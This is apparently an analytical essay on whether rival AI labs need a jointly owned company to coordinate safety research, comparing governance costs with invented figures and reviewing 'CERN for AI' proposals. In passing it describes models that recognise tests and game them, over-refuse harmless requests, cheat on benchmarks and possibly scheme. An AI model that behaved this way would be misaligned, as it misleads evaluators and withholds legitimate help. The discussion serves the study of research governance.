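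This record fits the coordination argument, because activities with little interdependence have used light forms of governance. But it is a weak test, because the opportunism theory makes the same prediction for exercises that reveal few secrets. A highly interdependent project could have tested either theory, but nobody has reported one. If several laboratories had carried out such a project smoothly under a simple contract, that would count against Gulati and Singh's argument.

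The absence of joint ventures therefore does not prove that laboratories can manage without them. Companies may have chosen tasks that needed little coordination because a closer project would have been too hard to govern. Oxley and Sampson found that competitors in other industries often limited the scope of their alliances, and AI developers have at least as much knowledge to protect. Antitrust risk could also limit the scope of joint work.

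The limited collaboration between the laboratories does not show that they need a joint company. They may have avoided closer work because they had no research question that required it, or because each preferred to keep its best safety researchers in-house. A joint company would not give them such a question, and it would make the second problem worse if it needed the same researchers.

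## Whether tightly coupled safety research would need a joint entity

There is no real project of this kind to study, so this section uses a hypothetical one in which two laboratories develop a single training method to make models behave more safely. One trains the model and the other writes the tests. After a few rounds, the model stops deceiving its users in the tests, but the testers find that it has only learned to recognize when it is being tested. They rewrite the tests to look like ordinary office work. The new tests reveal that the model now refuses many harmless requests, so the trainers change what they reward. After the next round, the model passes half of the new tests every time, so the testers have to replace that half too.

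Each round of training changes the tests, and the tests change the next round, so the tasks are reciprocally interdependent in Thompson's sense. Suppose also that both laboratories are honest, want the same result, and have no concerns about knowledge leaks or antitrust law. If they still need a joint company to run the project, the reason must be coordination.

### The decisions that cross the boundary

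Each laboratory can make most decisions on its own. The trainers can repair their software or spread the work over more chips without asking the testers, and the testers can decide who writes which test. Some joint decisions are predictable enough to schedule. At the end of every round, for example, the partners can discuss which behaviours to test next.

Coordination costs come mostly from joint decisions that nobody planned. For example, a test may fail, and the trainers may think its wording is ambiguous while the testers think the model has found a loophole. The partners then have to decide whether to change the test or the training, and a wrong guess wastes a round. They may also have to decide whether to stop a round early, whether to throw away its results, or how much usefulness to give up for a gain in safety.

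If a round takes two weeks, the project has 26 rounds in a year. If each round involves three unplanned joint decisions, the partners face 78 such decisions a year.

### Four arrangements compared

The partners could sign a plain contract and let their two project leaders negotiate each decision. They could add a steering committee, or agree by contract to follow one director. Or they could set up a jointly owned company with its own manager. The table compares the total staff-days each arrangement would require. All the numbers are invented for illustration.

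| Arrangement | Fixed cost | Cost per unplanned joint decision | Total for 10 decisions | Total for 40 | Total for 78 | Total for 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain contract | 0 | 5 | 50 | 200 | 390 | 3,000 |
| Steering committee | 60 | 2 | 80 | 140 | 216 | 1,260 |
| Director appointed by contract | 120 | 1 | 130 | 160 | 198 | 720 |
| Jointly owned company | 400 | 1 | 410 | 440 | 478 | 1,000 |

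The committee requires a fixed 60 staff-days but saves three per decision compared with the plain contract, so it breaks even after 20 decisions. Appointing a director takes another 60 staff-days and saves one more per decision, so the director is better than the committee above 60 decisions. The company is never the best option, because it takes 280 more staff-days than the director to set up and run and settles decisions no faster.

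In the table, the company beats the committee above 340 decisions, but the whole saving comes from having one person decide, which the director also provides. A researcher who compared only the company and the committee might miss this and conclude that very interdependent partners need equity.

Wernerfelt (1997), in *On the Nature and Scope of the Firm*, gives a theoretical reason to expect this pattern. He compares several ways a buyer can obtain a series of services from a worker. In a hierarchy, the two negotiate a wage once, the boss then describes the services one by one, and either side can leave at will. This arrangement has the lowest adjustment costs when the work needs frequent and varied adjustments. A price list is better when only a few adjustments are possible, and negotiating as needed is better when adjustments are rare. This definition of hierarchy doesn't require the boss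 to own the equipment, so a director appointed by contract seems to qualify.

Wernerfelt argues in *The Adaptation Cost Theory of the Firm and the Resource-Based View* that one broad bargain is cheaper than many small ones, but that people who keep switching between services lose the benefits of specialization. A director who can send testers to help with training in a busy week may therefore get less out of them than the table suggests.

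### What ownership adds to authority

The table assumes that people would obey a director appointed by contract as readily as they would obey a company's manager, but they may not. The trainers still depend on their own employer for promotion, and the employer may need its chips for a product launch in the same week that the director wants to repeat a round. The employer and the director may also disagree in good faith about how far the director's authority extends.

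Suppose these problems raise the staff time needed under the director from 1 to 1.5 staff-days per decision. The director then uses less staff time than the committee only above 120 decisions, so the committee becomes the best choice for the hypothetical project's 78 decisions. The company now saves half a staff-day per decision compared with the director, but it needs 560 decisions to recover the additional 280 staff-days. That is more than two unplanned joint decisions every working day of the year.

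The case for equity therefore depends on what ownership adds to authority. A company that owns its chips and employs its researchers can repeat a round without asking either parent. If it rents the chips from the parents and borrows their staff, its manager has the same difficulties as the director. Each decision then also takes 1.5 staff-days, and the company never beats the director. Buying chips and hiring people avoids this but adds fixed overhead. If that overhead rises from 400 to 700 staff-days, the company beats the weaker director only above 1,160 decisions.

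A joint company could require less staff time than separate contracts if it ran many projects. Five separate contracts with a director would take 600 staff-days to set up, while one company would take 400 if its fixed setup time did not grow with the number of projects. But the laboratories could also spread the work of setting up a director across all five projects by signing one framework contract and keeping the same director.

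Ownership of the joint company also does not affect whether the parents use the method. Each laboratory has to fit it to its own commercial models, which the joint company does not control. Researchers who stay with their employers can easily discuss this with the product engineers there. Moving them to a joint company removes the boundary between the two research teams but creates one between those teams and each parent's product engineers. If this led to 40 more unplanned decisions at five staff-days each, the joint company's total for the imaginary project would rise from 478 to 678 staff-days, compared with 390 for a plain contract.

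### Why people propose a joint laboratory

Many people have nevertheless proposed a joint AI laboratory, often called a "CERN for AI". The proposals range from a centre for safety research to a single project that builds the world's most capable models. Most of the reasons given for them have little to do with coordinating interdependent tasks.

Money is one of the most common reasons for creating a joint entity. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that CERN, the International Space Station and the fusion project ITER all have fixed costs beyond the budgets of individual universities and even some countries. The Centre for Future Generations' *CERN for AI* argues that competing to build large general-purpose models takes more investment than any single European actor can afford. Its sequel, *Building CERN for AI*, repeats an estimate of €30–35 billion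 for the first three years.

This is a good reason for universities and small countries to pool their money, but a weak one for two leading AI developers, which already have the computing power to train such models. A different funding argument does apply to them. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) notes that safety research may be underfunded because it is a public good, which benefits everyone whether or not they paid for it. A joint fund could solve that problem without moving the researchers.

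Other plans propose joint work mainly for security reasons. The Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* (2024) describes a proposal to centralize the training of frontier models in one facility, alongside an international agency that monitors computing power. A single site is easier to guard and inspect than many. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage wants companies and countries to develop secure chips and data centres together before they pool their knowledge of how to make models more capable.

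Brundage suggests that companies might build such data centres through a joint venture. They could share government-provided power and physical security, but each company would have its own chips. Equity makes sense here because the partners would jointly own facilities that are expensive to duplicate. The venture would require very little coordination of research, because each company's computing work would stay separate.

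Other proposals try to solve a problem of trust. Brundage believes that a single project with a large lead could take its time over safety, whereas closely matched companies are under pressure to hurry. Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* that the two countries should back one laboratory together instead of racing. According to a summary by PYMNTS, Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy have also discussed a joint international laboratory as a response to the risks of highly advanced AI. In the terms of the alliance literature, a race is a cooperation problem, because each developer might prefer to slow down if the others did but cannot rely on them to do so. Common control over the speed of development could help even if the developers' research tasks were unconnected.

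Coordination is one of the reasons given for a joint entity. The safety project proposed in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* would give researchers computing power, engineers and access to models, and is meant to benefit from "tighter information flows". Brundage complains that the best safety engineer currently helps only one project, which may not be the most advanced. But that engineer could help several companies in turn, for example by testing their models, without the companies running joint experiments, so Brundage's argument is mainly about where to use scarce people.

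The Centre for Future Generations' blueprint comes closest to Gulati and Singh's argument. It has two tracks. In the first, programme directors coordinate networks of outside universities and companies. The second uses in-house teams, partly to protect sensitive results and partly because some work, such as scaling up large models and integrating ideas from many contributors, needs people to collaborate closely for a long time. This second reason resembles Thompson's rule that reciprocally interdependent people belong in one unit, and it implies that other research can stay distributed.

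The blueprint also describes a problem that could arise even among honest researchers. A team may hesitate to develop an algorithm that needs a new kind of chip because the chip does not exist, while hardware engineers see no reason to design the chip without the algorithm. The Centre for Future Generations proposes "systems engineers" who follow every team's work and can arrange for both projects to start. It reports that DARPA, the American defence research agency, spent 7–9 percent of its research budget on such people in 2017. Coordination is therefore a reason to hire staff who can see across teams, but a group of companies could do that by contract, without a joint entity.

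### What CERN owns

The example of the real CERN also gives limited support for having a company employ all the researchers. *AI relevant regulation CERN* reports that about 2,500 engineers and technicians design, build and maintain the accelerators and other equipment, and that they make up most of the permanent staff. Scientists apply to use the facilities by proposing experiments, and 11,175 from around the world used them in 2021. Chatham House likewise describes CERN's main function as providing infrastructure that is too expensive for others, above all the Large Hadron Collider.

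CERN thus has a permanent organization for the shared machine, while visiting groups do much of the science. The ATLAS institutes, for example, worked on their detector without a common employer. *The European Commission is playing with words*, a Science|Business article criticizing the European Union's plans, praises CERN for bringing people and equipment together in one place. It adds that the scientists return to their home institutions after stays of varying length and take what they have learned with them.

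Two AI laboratories that copied this model closely would jointly own a computing cluster but keep employing their own researchers. A director appointed by contract could then decide how the project used the cluster without taking chips away from either laboratory's products. That would remove one reason the director has weaker authority. It would not change who decides the researchers' promotions, and the laboratories would need enough joint work to keep an expensive cluster in use.

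### The critics

*A CERN for AI is a distraction* objects that the main obstacle to AI safety is a lack of enforcement and political will, rather than a lack of research. It favours an international treaty setting limits that developers must not cross, followed by an agency to verify compliance, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. It describes a new European laboratory as politically realistic but predicts that the laboratory would lag behind the leading companies and do little for safety. It argues that merging the leading companies' projects and pausing development would help more, but that their chief executives would never agree.

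This is a strong objection to proposals that rely on a joint laboratory to stop a race. It matters less for the imaginary project, because an inspector cannot tell two honest teams whether a test or a training method is at fault. *A CERN for AI is a distraction* also acknowledges that its conclusion depends on its premises. Someone who thinks safety still lacks basic methods could reasonably want both inspectors and joint research.

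Another objection is that a joint entity would take researchers away from the developers. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* warns that safety research may work best close to the development of new models, where researchers understand the systems and the company keeps their expertise. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) adds that a joint project could weaken leading laboratories' incentive to do their own safety research. Both suggest dual appointments, in which a researcher works for the joint project and the developer at once. This keeps researchers connected with the product engineers, but it brings back the two employers that a joint company was supposed to replace.

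Bureaucracy is a further risk. Brundage concedes that a large joint project could become ineffective, especially if its voting rules lead to lowest-common-denominator decisions. He also thinks it would need special permission under antitrust law. *Building Big Science from the Bottom Up* accepts that AI safety research lacks the coordination of big science, including shared infrastructure like CERN's, but argues that large-scale collaboration should grow from the bottom up. Brundage also proposes a gradual start, in which one company might contribute 1 percent of its computing power, a second might match it, and the first might then raise its share to 3 percent. This limits what each company can lose if the other withdraws, and it would let the partners find out how many joint decisions their work requires before they pay to set up a joint company.

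Even the planned standards authority, a much lighter joint body than a laboratory, has met resistance. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards and wanted each company to be responsible for its own products.

### Splitting the work and sharing people

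The partners in the imaginary project could make their work less interdependent. If the testers changed the tests only after every third round, and the number of unplanned decisions fell in proportion, there would be 26 such decisions instead of 78. The steering committee would then require the fewest staff-days, at 112, followed by the plain contract at 130 and the director at 146.

This saving would leave the trainers working with outdated tests for up to six weeks, and the model might spend that time learning to pass them without becoming any safer. But some separation between trainers and testers is useful, because testers who see every change to the training may unconsciously write tests that suit it. The laboratories could therefore keep a set of hidden tests and use them only at the end of the project, which requires no joint decisions in between.

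Seconding staff would make the remaining decisions easier. A tester who works in the trainers' office for three months can often tell, without arranging a meeting, whether a failure comes from the test or from the training. Suppose exchanging a few people adds 30 staff-days to the committee's fixed overhead and reduces the time per decision from 2 staff-days to 1.2. The committee would then need about 184 staff-days for 78 decisions, fewer than the 198 needed even with the stronger director. SEMATECH's members likewise lent engineers to a common site, though that site also had its own management.

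In September 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic would give outside evaluators permanent access like that of employees, ETV Bharat reported. The promise suggests that a developer can let outsiders work closely with its staff without sharing ownership, although evaluators are not research partners. This would be even easier in the imaginary project, because neither laboratory fears a leak.

Shared tools can also help. If both teams see every test result as soon as a run ends, the testers can prepare for changes in the training before anyone tells them. The access these tools must provide depends on the research. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* points out that outsiders can develop evaluations and try to break a model's safeguards through a programming interface. Research on a model's internal workings needs access to its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, but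 may not need the newest and most sensitive model. Work on a training method might not need that model either. Two laboratories could develop the method on a model whose weights are public, and each could then try it on its own models. The method might not work there, but neither laboratory would have to put a commercial model under joint control.

### AI systems that do part of the research

AI systems now do some of this research, which could change the number of joint decisions and their coordination costs. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), agents built with Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct one kind of bad behaviour at a time, such as deception or flattery. An agent searched the literature, proposed a method, trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and used safety benchmark results to improve the method over many rounds.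 The best methods could outperform ideas from 28 experienced human researchers, but the agents had an advantage because the humans did not revise their ideas in this way. Guidance from experienced researchers did not improve the agents' performance.

With such short rounds, the imaginary project could produce enough joint decisions for a jointly owned company to need the least staff time. If a round took one hour and the agents worked day and night for 250 days, they would complete 6,000 rounds. An unplanned joint decision in every fiftieth round would make 120 decisions, at which point the weaker director and the committee would need the same number of staff-days. One in every tenth round would make 600, and the company would then need 1,000 staff-days, compared with 1,020 for the weaker director.

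But the same agents could lower the cost of each decision. When the trainers and testers disagree about a failed test, an agent could try both explanations overnight, leaving the partners less to argue about. If this halved the cost per decision in all four arrangements, the company would beat the weaker director only above 1,120 decisions.

The agents' success was also on the easier half of the project. They trained models against benchmarks for known failures, whereas the imaginary testers have to discover new failures and keep changing the tests. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) studied how humans direct research agents that create benchmarks, and found that humans still played a pivotal part, particularly in coming up with ideas. If this holds for safety tests, the trainers could finish many rounds while the testers were still thinking about the next test. The partners would then need a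 common owner less urgently than they would need more testers or a rule that pauses training until the new tests are ready.

Agents could also bring back the distrust that the example excluded. On HackBench, a benchmark in *Aligning Autoresearch*, current agents were not good enough at locating hacks, the tricks that earn a high score without doing the intended task. An honest laboratory could therefore share a result that its agents had obtained by cheating. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) examines a more ambitious plan, in which each generation of agents helps to make the next one safe and humans leave more and more of the research to the agents. The plan ends with an estimate of the probability that the next agent is not scheming (secretly pursuing its own goals), and it works only if the first agent is not scheming.

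Two laboratories that followed this plan together would have to rely on each other's agents as well as each other's staff. Each would have good reason to inspect the other's agents and repeat some of their experiments, even if it trusted all of the other's staff. Shared ownership would do little to reduce this checking, because a joint company that used the same agents would have to check them just as carefully.
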